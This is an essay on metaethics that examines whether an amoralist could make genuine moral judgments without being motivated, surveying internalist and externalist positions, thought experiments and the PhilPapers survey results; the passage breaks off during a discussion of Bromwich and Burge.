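# The Amoralist: Could an Agent Know What Is Right and Not Care?

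## What is an amoralist, and why does it matter whether one is possible?

In moral philosophy, an amoralist is someone who appears to make sincere moral judgments but has no motivation to act on them. She seems to know right from wrong, but judging an act wrong gives her no inclination to avoid it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person could exist. The question belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true.

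Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gave a much-discussed example in her article "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (1999). Virginia wants Patrick to help victims of political persecution, and she appeals to explicitly moral considerations. Patrick accepts all of them and agrees that it would be right to help, but he doesn't care. Robert Johnson (2001), in a commentary on the article, lists the easy explanations that the story excludes, which are that Patrick is lying, is weak-willed, or lacks the moral concepts he needs. John Skorupski (2001) quotes Svavarsdóttir's verdict that Patrick "knew what was right in the circumstances, but could not have cared less".

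### People who are not amoralists

A weak-willed person thinks she ought to visit her sick father but watches television instead. She wanted to go, but another desire was stronger, or she never got round to it. Skorupski points out that the verdict on Patrick rules out both explanations, because on that verdict he had no motivation to help at all.

Depression is a harder case, because a severely depressed person may have no motivation to do what she thinks right. R. Jay Wallace (2001) imagines two versions of Patrick. One is depressed: he believes that he has an obligation to help and that this counts strongly in favour of helping, but he can't bring himself to care. The other is a cynic, who accepts that morality requires him to help but denies that this counts in favour of his doing anything. Wallace thinks the Patrick of the story sounds like the cynic, and the cynic is the more interesting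 figure. Depression drains motivation generally, so we learn little from it about moral judgment in particular. The cynic may pursue his career and hobbies energetically and lack motivation only where morality is concerned.

An amoralist also differs from someone who values evil. Milton's Satan, who resolves to make evil his good, is attracted to wrongness, while an amoralist is neither attracted to it nor repelled by it. Michael Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, mentions perverse agents like Satan, who act on the very considerations that they know count against the act.

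Finally, some people doubt that there are any moral facts. J. L. Mackie's "error theory" holds that ordinary moral judgments are all false, because they attribute to actions a kind of built-in authority that nothing has. Someone who gives up moral judgment because Mackie has persuaded them has no moral judgments left to ignore. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink distinguished a familiar kind of sceptic, who doubts that moral facts exist, from the amoralist sceptic, who grants that they exist and asks why he should care about them. Brink takes "Why should I be moral?" to be a fair question, and he counts it against a theory of moral judgment if the theory implies that no one in Patrick's position could ask it.

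### What internalists and externalists disagree about

In *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011) use "moral judgment" to mean the mental state of holding that an act is right, wrong or required, rather than the act of saying so. A hypocrite can say that eating meat is wrong without holding that view, and someone who stays silent can hold it.

In the simplest version given in Björklund and colleagues' survey, motivational internalism (internalism, for short) is the view that, necessarily, a person who judges that she morally ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Internalists usually mean this as a conceptual truth. On their view, a state of mind that came with no motivation at all would not count as a moral judgment, much as a married man does not count as a bachelor.

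Motivational externalism (externalism, for short) is the view that this is false. Externalists can agree that almost everyone who thinks an act wrong would rather avoid it, but they deny that this connection has to hold. Svavarsdóttir (2001), replying to her critics, wrote that no externalist would deny that the connection is pervasive. Externalists think moral judgments motivate people because most people also care about being moral, or about one another. Someone without those concerns could make the same judgment and not be motivated at all.

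Internalists require only that someone who makes a moral judgment have a little motivation to act on it. A man who thinks he should give away a tenth of his income, briefly feels moved to do it, and buys a boat instead fits their view. Plato, as Mackie read him, made the far stronger claim that knowledge of the Good overrides every contrary inclination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers seem to agree that moral motivation does not ordinarily override all other motives, but otherwise take no position on how strong it is.

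So a long record of wrongdoing doesn't by itself prove that someone is an amoralist. Externalists need a person with no moral motivation at all, and a complete lack of motivation is hard to observe. As Wallace notes, an internalist can always say that Patrick has some tendency to help that is too weak to show in anything he does.

Readers often confuse internalism with two theses about reasons. Moral rationalists hold that a moral obligation always gives the agent a reason to comply. Reasons internalists hold that a person has a reason to act only if sound deliberation from her present motives could move her to act. The internalism at issue here is a different claim, that everyone who makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it. Some philosophers call it "judgment internalism" to avoid the confusion.

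### Three claims that clash

Much of the interest in amoralists comes from a puzzle that Smith made the starting point of his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates it. Slightly simplified, the puzzle consists of three claims, each of which looks plausible alone:

- Moral judgments are beliefs about matters of fact. (This is cognitivism.)
- Belief moves no one to act without a desire, and a desire is a separate state from any belief. (This is the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume.)
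- Anyone who makes a moral judgment necessarily has some motivation to act on it. (This is internalism.)

Suppose Anna judges that she ought to send money for famine relief. If cognitivism is true, her judgment is a belief. If the Humean theory is true, her motivation to send the money also requires a desire. Because the desire is separate from the belief, someone else could have the belief without the desire. That person would make the same moral judgment as Anna but have no motivation to act on it. Internalists say no such person can exist, so we must reject or weaken at least one of these claims.

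Non-cognitivists, of whom Smith's example is A. J. Ayer, reject the claim that moral judgments are beliefs. For them, to judge that stealing is wrong is to be against stealing, in roughly the way that a desire is for or against something. They therefore have no gap between judgment and motivation to explain. But moral judgments look very much like descriptions of how things are, and non-cognitivists have to explain that appearance away.

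Philippa Foot, Smith's example of an externalist, rejected the necessary connection between moral judgment and motivation. On this view, a moral judgment is an ordinary belief, and whether it motivates someone depends on what else that person wants. Svavarsdóttir proposes that a "desire to be moral" provides the motivation. She thinks this desire is common but not universal, and Patrick lacks it.

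Anti-Humeans such as John McDowell think a moral belief can motivate a person without the help of an independent desire. Some think the belief motivates directly, and others think it produces a desire that does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both groups attribute a failure of motivation to a failure of understanding. An anti-Humean will suspect that Patrick hasn't fully understood what is at stake for the people he declines to help.

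Smith keeps all three claims by qualifying the necessary connection. On his version, a person who judges an act right has some motivation to do it, other things being equal. He analyses the judgment as a belief about what everyone would want if they were fully rational. It is irrational to hold that belief without the matching desire, but people are sometimes irrational and may lack the desire. The three claims no longer contradict each other, because some people can judge an act right without being motivated to do it. This is a weaker internalism than the one in the list, and philosophers call views of this kind conditional internalism. Thirty years after the book, Smith still regards the clash as the central organizing problem in metaethics.

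### Why one possible amoralist would be enough

Non-cognitivists have used two of the claims to argue against the third. If moral judgments necessarily motivate, and beliefs alone never do, then moral judgments are not beliefs. This would mean that people who call slavery wrong are not fundamentally stating a fact. The first premise, internalism, must hold without exception for the argument to work, so one possible amoralist would refute it. That would not prove cognitivism, but it would remove a premise from the best-known argument against it.

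Finding morally motivated people, however many, cannot show that the connection between moral judgment and motivation is necessary, because externalists expect to find them too. A single amoralist would show that it isn't necessary, and that amoralist need not be an actual person. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, distinguishes whether amoralists are logically possible, whether they are metaphysically possible, and whether the laws of nature allow them. Since most internalists are making a claim about concepts, a coherent description of an amoralist would be enough to refute them, even if human psychology never produced one.

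The two sides dispute whether this description is coherent. Brink complained that internalists don't take the amoralist seriously enough, and insisted that such a person is at least conceivable. Lenman replied that this begs the question, because the amoralist is conceivable if and only if externalism is true. That is a fair reply to Brink's bare insistence, and an equally fair reply to an internalist who simply announces that amoralists are inconceivable.

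Svavarsdóttir tried to get past this standoff with an argument about the burden of proof. She describes Patrick's conduct in terms that both sides can accept, and treats it as something that needs explaining. He may have a hidden inclination to help, he may not really be making a moral judgment, or he may be making one and not care. An internalist has to reject the third explanation as incoherent before looking any further. Svavarsdóttir holds that anyone who excludes a hypothesis with no evident defect must give an argument for excluding it, and here that argument cannot be internalism itself.

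Johnson objects that theories should be judged on how well they explain the evidence as a whole. If internalism better explains moral behaviour in general, its defenders can reasonably look for another interpretation of an odd case. He also asks why Virginia, a sensible woman, would keep citing injustice and cruelty to a man who plainly has no desire to be moral. In his view, she must see moral considerations as able to move people by themselves, since otherwise arguing with him would be pointless.

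Svavarsdóttir answers that many people do give up on people like Patrick, and that those who persist may hope the details will move him. This seems right. A description of torture can stir pity in someone who has no interest in duty, so Virginia's persistence makes sense whether or not internalism is true. Johnson's point about patterns is better, but it does not meet the burden of proof. If internalism fits the overall evidence better, that is a reason to prefer it, but Svavarsdóttir is challenging the assumption that the externalist explanation is not even a candidate.

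Her argument is modest, though. It stops internalists from assuming their view without argument in theories of moral judgment, but it leaves open whether Patrick's judgments are genuine. Skorupski and Wallace both accept that she has a good case against internalism as she defines it, but they defend other links between morality and motivation.

### How philosophers divide

Professional opinion is close to evenly split. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran large surveys of philosophers in 2009 and 2020, the PhilPapers Surveys, and both included a question about moral motivation. The table gives the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each view. The first three rows come from PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, a page of survey results, and the figures for metaethicists from Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

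| Respondents | Internalism | Externalism |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: 931 philosophers in 99 departments | 34.9% | 29.8% |
| 2020: comparable departments | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| 2020: all 1,429 who gave an answer | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| 2020: metaethicists | 41.2% | 44.8% |

Only the top two rows give a fair comparison over time. They include people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue, which lowers both percentages, while the lower rows exclude them. In comparable departments, externalism overtook internalism. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) lists this among the largest shifts between the surveys. It is not among the ten largest shifts for people who answered both surveys, so newcomers may account for much of it. The response rate in 2020 was 23%, and a gap of two or three points in either direction means little.

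In 2020, 586 respondents leaned towards internalism and only 339 towards non-cognitivism, so at least 247 internalists did not lean towards the theory that philosophers originally used internalism to support. The cognitivists among them must either reject the Humean theory or hold a weakened form of internalism.

The dispute also bears on machines. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If he is right, a machine far more intelligent than any human could work out what morality requires and still pursue a goal such as making paperclips, unless something like internalism guarantees that moral knowledge comes with some motivation to act on it.

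## Which versions of internalism can the amoralist refute?

Philosophers now use "internalism" for several different views, and a case that refutes one may not refute another. The strongest is simple internalism, which makes no exception for a person's state of mind. The best-known argument for non-cognitivism depends on this version, which is also the easiest to attack.

### Cases against simple internalism

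Michael Stocker described a well-known case in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). A politician who once worked hard to improve the lives of suffering people all over the world now cares only about his family and friends. He knows he could still do a great deal of good, but he no longer wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar aid worker, who helps the sick and poor for twenty years, concludes that she has done enough, and loses all motivation to continue while still judging that she ought to. Stocker's case is clearer, because a woman who thinks she has done enough may no longer think she ought to do more.

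Other cases involve a general loss of motivation. Tenenbaum (2009), in *Evaluation without Motivation?*, discusses accidie, an old name for spiritual torpor. Someone with accidie apparently still accepts that various things are valuable but has no motivation to pursue any of them.

Alfred Mele (1996) uses depression in a thought experiment, which Smith (1997) describes in a commentary. On an imaginary planet, most adults have a standing desire to do whatever morality requires, and without that desire they would never try to do it. A woman there suffers a trauma and becomes so depressed that she loses the desire. She says she still believes she has a certain obligation but has no motivation to fulfil it. Psychologists give her lie-detector tests, brain scans and behavioural tests, and the results all support what she says. If this story is coherent, simple internalism is false. Michael Cholbi,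 whose work Björklund and colleagues report, argues that real depression doesn't remove moral motivation in the way such examples assume, but Mele's argument requires only that such a case be possible.

Bedke (2008), in *Moral judgment purposivism*, adds the case of a normally virtuous person who is not ill but whose moral judgment fails to motivate her on one occasion. Internalists often say that an amoralist who calls an act "wrong" means only that other people call it wrong. Bedke thinks this reply is desperate when applied to a momentary lapse, and he seems right. If a woman sincerely condemns lying on Monday and Wednesday, it would be odd to insist that she was only reporting public opinion when she condemned it on Tuesday without being motivated.

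The best defence of simple internalism develops Wallace's point that a motive can be too weak to show in anything a person does. Eggers (2015), in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, adds that the politician's own report isn't conclusive either, because people are poor judges of motives that never lead to action. They may also take "motivation" to mean a felt urge, which internalists don't require.

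Eggers therefore looks for a situation in which even the weakest motive would be apparent. He borrows the idea from Hume, who imagined a being with no concern for others choosing between the prosperity and the ruin of nations. Hume thought such a being would be stuck, like a donkey between two equally unappealing pieces of wood. In Eggers's version, a man called M thinks lying is wrong and must choose between a world where people are honest and one where they frequently lie. M will live in neither world, and nobody will learn what he chose. He feels no compassion and has no prior desire to do what is right. Eggers thinks that M would choose the honest world, and that externalists have to say he couldn't choose at all.

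Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, makes the related point that moral motivation can take many forms. Someone who thinks swearing is wrong might try to stop swearing, but she might instead tell others not to, or vote for a party that opposes it. Stocker's politician may have lost only some forms of moral motivation, and if he would still press a button to end a famine, he isn't an amoralist.

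These points protect simple internalism against most real examples. They are less effective against imaginary ones, because an externalist can add that the politician wouldn't press the button. Eggers replies that only someone who already accepts externalism will find this addition plausible. He may be right, but his own test has a similar weakness. If we imagine that M has no desire to do right and no feeling for anyone, it isn't obvious that he would prefer honesty, and those who expect him to may be relying on internalism. Simple internalism could well be true of every actual person, but its defenders claim that it holds in every possible case, and most internalists have found that claim too strong to defend.

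### Adding a condition

Internalists most often retreat to conditional internalism. Björklund and colleagues give its general form: necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, then she has some motivation to do it *if she is in condition C*. The versions differ over what C is.

For Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, C is roughly psychological normality. Both are non-cognitivists and can treat a moral judgment as a desire-like disposition that produces active motivation only when the mind is working normally. A wine glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, though it won't break when someone drops it. Similarly, the depressed woman may keep her disposition while her illness prevents it from motivating her.

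The politician is harder to accommodate. He plans his days and works hard for his children, so by any ordinary standard he is psychologically normal. A defender could call his indifference to distant suffering abnormal, but then "normal" would mean little more than "in a state in which moral judgments motivate".

Smith and Christine Korsgaard prefer practical rationality as the condition. Korsgaard holds that reasons for action motivate us in so far as we are rational, and that things like rage, grief and depression can interfere. Smith calls his version the "practicality requirement". If someone judges that it is right to do something, then either she has some motivation to do it or she is practically irrational. The depressed woman and the politician can both make genuine moral judgments, but both are irrational if those judgments leave them unmoved. (McDowell and others choose moral perceptiveness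 instead: a person who sees her situation clearly enough will have the motivation.)

Adina Roskies (2003) objected that the practicality requirement may be empty. If being practically rational partly means wanting to do what one judges best, then Smith's claim is just the tautology that moral judgments motivate people unless they fail to. No amoralist could refute that claim, but it would be too trivial to be worth asserting.

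Smith's theory has an answer, because he can describe rationality without mentioning moral judgment. In his 2024 retrospective, Smith lists several ways that beliefs and desires are open to reasoned criticism. Beliefs about how to achieve something may reflect ignorance or error. A desire for a means may be out of proportion to the desire for the end. A person may fail to want something for its own sake that she would want if she vividly imagined it. Her desires may not form a coherent and unified set.

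Smith makes the link to morality by analyzing moral judgments as beliefs about what we would want if we were fully rational. If the politician believes he would want to help if he were fully rational, but has no desire to help, his desires conflict with his own belief. Smith already counts this kind of incoherence as a rational failing. The practicality requirement therefore follows from a theory of what moral judgments are. It is not an empty claim, because people can reject it by rejecting that theory.

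Roskies also complained that the requirement isn't specific to morality, since it applies equally to judgments about what is best in other respects. Smith can accept this. He thinks moral judgments are about reasons for action, so he should expect the requirement to apply to other judgments about reasons too.

But the answer depends entirely on the analysis. Wallace's cynic, who agrees that morality requires him to help but denies that this counts in favour of helping, doesn't appear to believe that he would want to help if he were fully rational. Smith has to say either that the cynic isn't really making a moral judgment or that his beliefs conflict. Smith himself now calls the book's route to its theory of value a dead end, although he thinks another route leads to much the same theory.

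Conditional internalism can also be challenged with a version of Mele's story. In his commentary, Smith alters the story so that the woman loses her motivation without becoming depressed, and the psychologists find that she isn't irrational either. He argues that anyone who thinks the original story refutes simple internalism should think the altered one refutes conditional internalism, which is his own view. He would rather reject both stories because they start from the assumption that moral motivation depends on a general desire to do what morality requires, and internalists of either kind deny that people need such a desire.

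The parallel isn't exact. We know that depression can drain motivation, and psychologists can test for it. It is much less clear how a brain scan could show that a person's indifference to her own moral judgment is rational, which is the point in dispute. A conditional internalist can therefore accept Mele's story and still ask for more evidence about the altered one, but he can't dismiss the rational amoralist merely by pointing to cases of illness.

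Bedke instead objects that conditional claims are more about rational or virtuous people than about moral judgments. Conditional internalists also can't use the old argument for non-cognitivism, because it requires a link between moral judgment and motivation that has no exceptions.

### Motivation in the background

Some internalists accept that even a healthy and rational person can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it. Björklund and colleagues call this view deferred internalism. It holds that, necessarily, a person who judges that she morally ought to do something either has some motivation to do it or has made a judgment suitably connected to other moral judgments that do motivate.

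The connected judgments might be the amoralist's own earlier ones. If a woman once devoted herself to others and now cares only about herself, it makes sense to say that she still thinks a life of service is good. This may seem less natural to say of someone who has never cared about other people. Blackburn applies the idea to Milton's Satan, who can turn against the good because he first knew it as an angel. Blackburn grants that externalists "can win individual battles" over such characters, but he thinks the characters depend on a normal connection between ethics and motivation, just as a joint can be out of position only if it has a proper position.

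For Jamie Dreier, the background can be either the person's own past moral motivation or her judgments' connection to a practice in which moral judgments often motivate. Bedke thinks the community matters more, because he can conceive of a lifelong amoralist who makes real moral judgments among people who care about morality. Jon Tresan also develops a communal version, in which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with the same content come with motivation in the believer's community.

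To test communal internalism, we have to imagine a society in which nobody has ever been moved by the thought that something is wrong. Lenman describes a planet called Amorality, whose universities have morality departments. Their "moral scientists" discover moral facts and record them accurately, but the discoveries never affect what anyone wants or does. Lenman finds the story preposterous, and he thinks it shouldn't be preposterous if externalism is true.

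He compares it with a planet of beings who don't eat. Their scientists might study a property that happens to belong to exactly the foods we find delicious. Our chefs would be delighted by the results, but the scientists wouldn't have been studying deliciousness, because they have no such concept.

Lenman concludes that a single amoralist among us is impossible too. Bedke replies that this doesn't follow. A practice may need many of its participants to be sincere without needing all of them to be. If nobody had ever intended to keep a promise, for example, there might be no such thing as a promise, but a con man who never intends to keep his word still makes real promises.

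Joshua Gert and Mele answered Lenman by imagining a planet called Alpha, whose inhabitants are born with a strong tendency to develop a desire to do whatever they morally ought. A worldwide catastrophe leaves them all deeply listless, and they still make moral judgments but have no motivation to act on them. Bedke agrees that this seems possible, so present motivation in the community can't be necessary for moral judgment. But he points out that moral judgments on Alpha have a history of guiding conduct, and that we might become less willing to call them moral judgments if the listlessness lasted.

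So Bedke removes the history as well. In Amoralsville, a dictator severely punishes behaviour that we would mostly call wrong. The residents keep contracts and help one another, but only out of fear. Then they pick up our radio broadcasts, learn our moral vocabulary and begin to correctly classify actions as "right" and "wrong". Talking this way becomes a fad, but it never affects what anyone does. Bedke's intuition is that the residents aren't making moral judgments, because their talk lacks the action-guiding role of such judgments.

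The case is better than Lenman's, since the residents can learn from us whatever descriptive meaning moral words have. But they learned the words from people whom moral judgments motivate, so on Dreier's version their judgments may be connected to our practice. Bedke therefore has to decide where a community ends before he can say that theirs contains no moral motivation. Some externalists also don't share his intuition. They say they can imagine amoralists without any background of motivation, and Bedke replies that they are tacitly imagining one.

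### Moral judgment as something with a purpose

Besides appealing to intuitions, Bedke proposes that a purpose of moral judgments is to motivate people to act accordingly, and that a mental state without this purpose isn't a moral judgment. He calls this view moral judgment purposivism.

Bedke takes the notion of purpose from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive and reproduce. That history gives a heart the purpose of pumping blood, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has that purpose. A water pump isn't a heart, even if someone uses it to pump blood. Bedke thinks moral practices spread in a similar way, through genes or culture or both, because they helped people cooperate. Judgments that moved people to cooperate would have done better than judgments that merely recorded obligations. An amoralist's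 judgment fails to motivate, which is what moral judgments are for, but it is still a moral judgment, just as a diseased heart is still a heart.

Bedke offers this as a discovery about what moral judgments are, comparable to the discovery that water is H2O. The main difficulty is an imagined community that came into existence by accident a moment ago, perhaps when lightning struck a swamp, and whose members talk and behave as we do. They have no evolutionary history, so on Bedke's view their apparent moral judgments have no purpose and don't count as moral judgments. He admits that many people will disagree. He considers counting any state sufficiently similar to our own moral judgments, but prefers to wait, in the hope that intuitions will shift as people learn more about how moral judgment evolved. His view is hard to accept, because the members of this community praise, blame and act on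 their judgments exactly as we do.

An externalist may also wonder how much she would have to give up to accept purposivism. Bedke concedes that his central idea would survive even if a separate desire supplied all the motivation. The amoralist does not refute purposivism, but that is largely because Bedke no longer claims that any particular judgment must motivate anyone.

### Planets and moral beliefs

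Tresan also addresses why the connection is necessary, whichever form it takes. His example is that, necessarily, a planet orbits a star, though this ignores the planets that astronomers now say drift alone. The connection is necessary because we don't call an object a planet unless it orbits a star, not because planets are made of something that forces them into orbit.

Moral judgments might be similar. Perhaps a belief counts as a moral judgment only if motivation accompanies it, even though the belief itself does not motivate anyone. Björklund and colleagues call this non-constitutional internalism, because the motivation need not be part of the judgment. It can be combined with any of the earlier versions, so the required motivation could be the judge's own or her community's, and the requirement could be conditional or unconditional.

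The analogy also helps answer another of Mele's arguments, summarized by the Brown Electronic Article Review Service. Mele argues that if moral beliefs necessarily motivate, a belief that could survive a loss of motivation isn't a moral belief. But presumably any belief could survive listlessness, so nobody would ever have had a moral belief. This doesn't follow on Tresan's view. The Earth is now a planet in his sense, even though it would stop being one if a passing star knocked it out of its orbit. Likewise, a belief could be a moral judgment now and stop being one if the motivation around it disappeared.

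This is a worse problem for non-cognitivists than the amoralist, because their argument from internalism fails even if internalism is true and no amoralist is possible. If the necessity lies in how we classify mental states, a moral judgment can be an ordinary belief accompanied by a separate desire. Tresan says cognitivists can "plug in the account of moral content they favor". He adds that the usual intuitions support nothing stronger. We may hesitate to say that an unmoved person has moral opinions, but our hesitation doesn't show whether moral opinions consist of desires.

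### The same cases against every version

The table shows whether, according to each view, the people in each case could be making genuine moral judgments if they had no moral motivation at all. The "lifelong amoralist" is a single person who has never cared about morality but lives among people who do.

| View | Mele's depressed woman | Stocker's politician | Lifelong amoralist | Alpha after the catastrophe | Amoralsville |
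|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple internalism | No | No | No | No | No |
| Conditional: normality | Yes | Only if abnormal | Only if abnormal | Yes | Only if abnormal |
| Conditional: rationality | Only if irrational | Only if irrational | Only if irrational | Only if irrational | Only if irrational |
| Deferred: own past | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deferred: communal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if past motivation counts | No |
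| Purposivism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Externalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the politician could exist as Stocker describes him, he refutes simple internalism. He also refutes the normality version, unless its defenders stretch the meaning of "normal". He refutes Smith's version only if he is also rational. A lifelong amoralist would refute the version that depends on a person's own past. No single amoralist could refute communal internalism or purposivism.

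Conditional internalism also, surprisingly, allows for a whole society that has never had any moral motivation, as long as everyone in it is irrational or abnormal. Anyone who shares Bedke's intuition about Amoralsville will therefore want a communal requirement as well as the condition, or instead of it.

### Who has to prove what

Svavarsdóttir demands an independent reason to rule out the possibility that Patrick is sincere but indifferent. This demand affects some of these views more than others. Simple internalists need to give her such a reason. The point about weak motives doesn't provide one, because it shows only that Patrick's behaviour fits their hypothesis as well as hers.

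Lenman answers more directly that externalists must first explain what Patrick's judgment amounts to, since otherwise we don't know what hypothesis we are considering. This is a fair demand, but externalists have tried to meet it, for instance by identifying goodness with human flourishing. Lenman has to show that such accounts fail before he can rule out the hypothesis.

Svavarsdóttir also has an explanation of why amoralists seem so puzzling. We expect people who bother to make moral judgments to care about morality, and she thinks the puzzlement should disappear once we learn of some other reason for making those judgments. This works well for a historian who judges dead kings because it is her job, but less well for Amoralsville, where the residents' judgments may still seem hollow even though the fad explains why they talk about right and wrong.

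Communal internalists agree that Patrick may make moral judgments without being moved by them, because they require only that such judgments move people in his community. They rule out a whole society of people like him, such as Amoralsville, by appealing to a case rather than by assuming internalism. An externalist who accepts Bedke's verdict on that case needs another explanation for it.

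## Does the amoralist really make moral judgments?

Patrick agrees that he has an obligation to help, but he doesn't care. If simple internalism is true, he isn't making a moral judgment. Internalists then need to say what he is doing instead, because he seems neither dishonest nor confused. R. M. Hare gave the best-known answer in *The Language of Morals* (1952).

### "Wrong" in inverted commas

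Hare thought that people use moral words mainly to guide action. A man who accepts "I ought to visit my father" as a moral judgment also accepts an instruction to himself, roughly "Let me visit him". Rønnow-Rasmussen explains in *Logic, Fact and Representation* (1993), a study of Hare's philosophy, that if the man makes no attempt to go, internalists conclude that he was insincere, weak-willed, or using "ought" in some unusual way.

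In what Hare called the inverted-commas use of moral words, the speaker makes no value judgment of her own and only refers to other people's. A guest at a monastery might whisper that it is wrong to talk at dinner, meaning only that the monks' rules forbid it. She could check this by asking a monk, and she can say it truthfully even if she has no objection to talking at dinner. On Hare's account, an amoralist uses moral words in the same way. When Patrick says that helping is his obligation, he means something like "People generally expect this of someone in my position". That is a claim about society, and nobody thinks that believing it has to motivate anyone.

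Hare also allowed that "I ought to do X" can report a feeling that one ought to do X. This reading might fit a man who still feels a twinge when he breaks a childhood rule he no longer accepts, but it doesn't fit Patrick, who shows no regret.

Someone who uses moral words in inverted commas need not be lying. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a criminal who regrets nothing pretends to be sorry in court and calls his crime "wrong", hoping that the judge will take him to be condemning himself and go easier on him. But the guest at the monastery isn't deceiving anyone, and Patrick, who has nothing to gain by pretending, is more like her.

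Not everyone could use moral words only in this way. Lenman points out that if each person used "good" to mean "what my fellows consider good", each would be reporting what the others think the others think, and so on forever. Hare likewise treated the inverted-commas use as secondary. Lenman's point is a good argument that some people must use moral words to express their own moral views. Externalists can accept it, because it doesn't show that those people must be motivated by their views.

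### An amoralist who disagrees with everyone

Brink and Svavarsdóttir object that an amoralist need not share the moral opinions of the people around her. Suppose that in a town, children inherit their parents' debts and have to work them off. Everyone thinks this is fair, including the debtors, except Vera, the clerk who keeps the records. She argues that it is unjust because a person cannot owe money under an agreement that others made before she was born. Vera is right, and she answers every objection well. But she argues only because she enjoys winning, and she feels nothing for the children and has no wish to see the practice end.

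If Vera used "unjust" to mean "what people here call unjust", her claim would be obviously false, and her neighbours could refute her by taking a vote. Instead they argue with her about debts and consent, because they think she is disagreeing with them. She can also say "Everyone here approves of it, and it's unjust" without contradicting herself.

Lenman replies that an amoralist may understand a society's moral code better than the people who accept it, just as an atheist may interpret Scripture better than believers do. If the townspeople would never punish a child for her father's crimes, Vera could be telling them that their own principles condemn inherited debt. This is better than Hare's original suggestion, because she is now reporting an implication of their code that they may have missed.

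Lenman admits that the reply works only for fairly small disagreements. If the townspeople believed in every kind of inherited guilt and Vera rejected all of it, she could no longer be interpreting their code. Lenman thinks that if an amoralist's opinions were this unusual, we would no longer know what she was talking about. Similarly, if someone told us that the gods are a gang of malevolent tadpoles, we would understand this as his own religion, but we would be baffled if he offered it as an interpretation of St Paul.

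But the comparison assumes that Vera is interpreting what other people think. She gives the same reasons a passionate reformer would give, and her neighbours could understand them equally well from either. They might wonder why she bothers, but they would know what she was claiming.

Internalists can retreat further and say that Vera is reporting the standards of an ideal critic, a well-informed, consistent and impartial person who may never have existed. On this view she can disagree radically with everyone, because a whole town can be mistaken about what such a critic would condemn.

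This fallback makes Vera's belief look a lot like a moral judgment. Some philosophers think that moral judgments are beliefs about what an ideal judge would approve of. Smith's analysis, which appeals to what everyone would want if fully rational, is similar. If a theory of this kind is right, Vera is making a moral judgment. An internalist who denies this has to say what a sincere moralist believes or feels that Vera doesn't. The natural answer is that the moralist is motivated, but the externalist is asking why we should accept that moral judgment requires motivation.

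The word "ideal" is also a problem. If the critic is ideal because she has correct moral views, Vera needs moral views of her own to work out what the critic would say. If the critic is merely well informed and impartial, Vera can still wonder whether the critic is wrong about the debts, which is a different question from what the critic thinks.

So Hare described a real way of talking that some indifferent people may use. Researchers have since asked members of the public whether they understand unmoved speakers this way. But Hare's account doesn't fit Vera, so internalists need another reason to deny that she makes moral judgments.

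### Colour words without sight

Smith suggested such a reason in *The Moral Problem*. Imagine a woman, blind from birth, with an instrument that lets her feel through her skin how surfaces reflect light. She learns to call tomatoes red and grass green, and she can discuss colours with sighted people without mistakes. Some philosophers would say she has the concept of red. Others would deny it, because they think having the concept partly consists in being able to have the right visual experiences. Smith argued that her reliable use of the word can't settle this disagreement. In the same way, Vera's reliable use of "unjust" can't settle whether she has moral concepts, because having them may partly consist in being disposed to be motivated. He concluded that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail". Philosophers have asked similar questions about words like "cruel", and now about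 language models, which also apply moral words reliably.

The analogy shows that externalists need more than the amoralist's correct use of moral terms to establish that she makes moral judgments. But as an argument for internalism, it assumes that motivation is related to the concept of wrongness as visual experience is to the concept of red, and there are reasons to doubt this.

If the blind woman gained her sight, she would presumably learn what red looks like. It is much less clear that Vera would learn anything about injustice if she began to care about it. McDowell could say that she would, since he traces failures of motivation to failures of understanding. Smith can't easily say so, because he accepts the Humean theory, on which Vera could acquire the desire without learning anything new.

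A painter who goes blind at fifty keeps her concept of red. By the same reasoning, someone who stops caring about morality should keep her moral concepts. The analogy may therefore count against people who have never cared, but it doesn't exclude Stocker's politician. Somebody also had to calibrate the instrument, presumably by checking it against what sighted people see. This suggests that colour concepts depend on there being sighted people in the community, which would support communal internalism at most.

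Smith thought internalists needed an argument independent of the analogy, and he looked for one in how good people's motives change when their moral judgments change.

### Does correct use show understanding?

Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* (2013), defends internalism in its simplest form. She thinks people make genuine moral judgments only if they understand them. Externalists assume that amoralists understand their moral judgments because amoralists apply moral words to the right things. Bromwich argues that this assumption is false, and that internalists can show this without presupposing internalism.

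Bromwich's main example comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert speaks good English and can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone else. But he has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects. He admits that people have sat on a few of them, and he thinks most would collapse under much weight. Bromwich takes this to show that a person can apply a word correctly without understanding it. In her view, Albert doesn't understand the concept of a sofa, because he denies something essential to it, that sofas are furniture for sitting on.

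Albert misunderstands what sofas are for, but he can still make judgments about them. We say that he disagrees with us and has a mistaken theory about sofas, which we couldn't say if he had no beliefs about them. Burge used cases of this kind to argue that people can think with concepts they only partly understand. If Vera is like Albert, then at worst she makes genuine moral judgments and is wrong about what morality is for. Sawyer, in *Minds and morals*, also argues that people can partly grasp concepts, and she thinks this could resolve the dispute between internalists and externalists.

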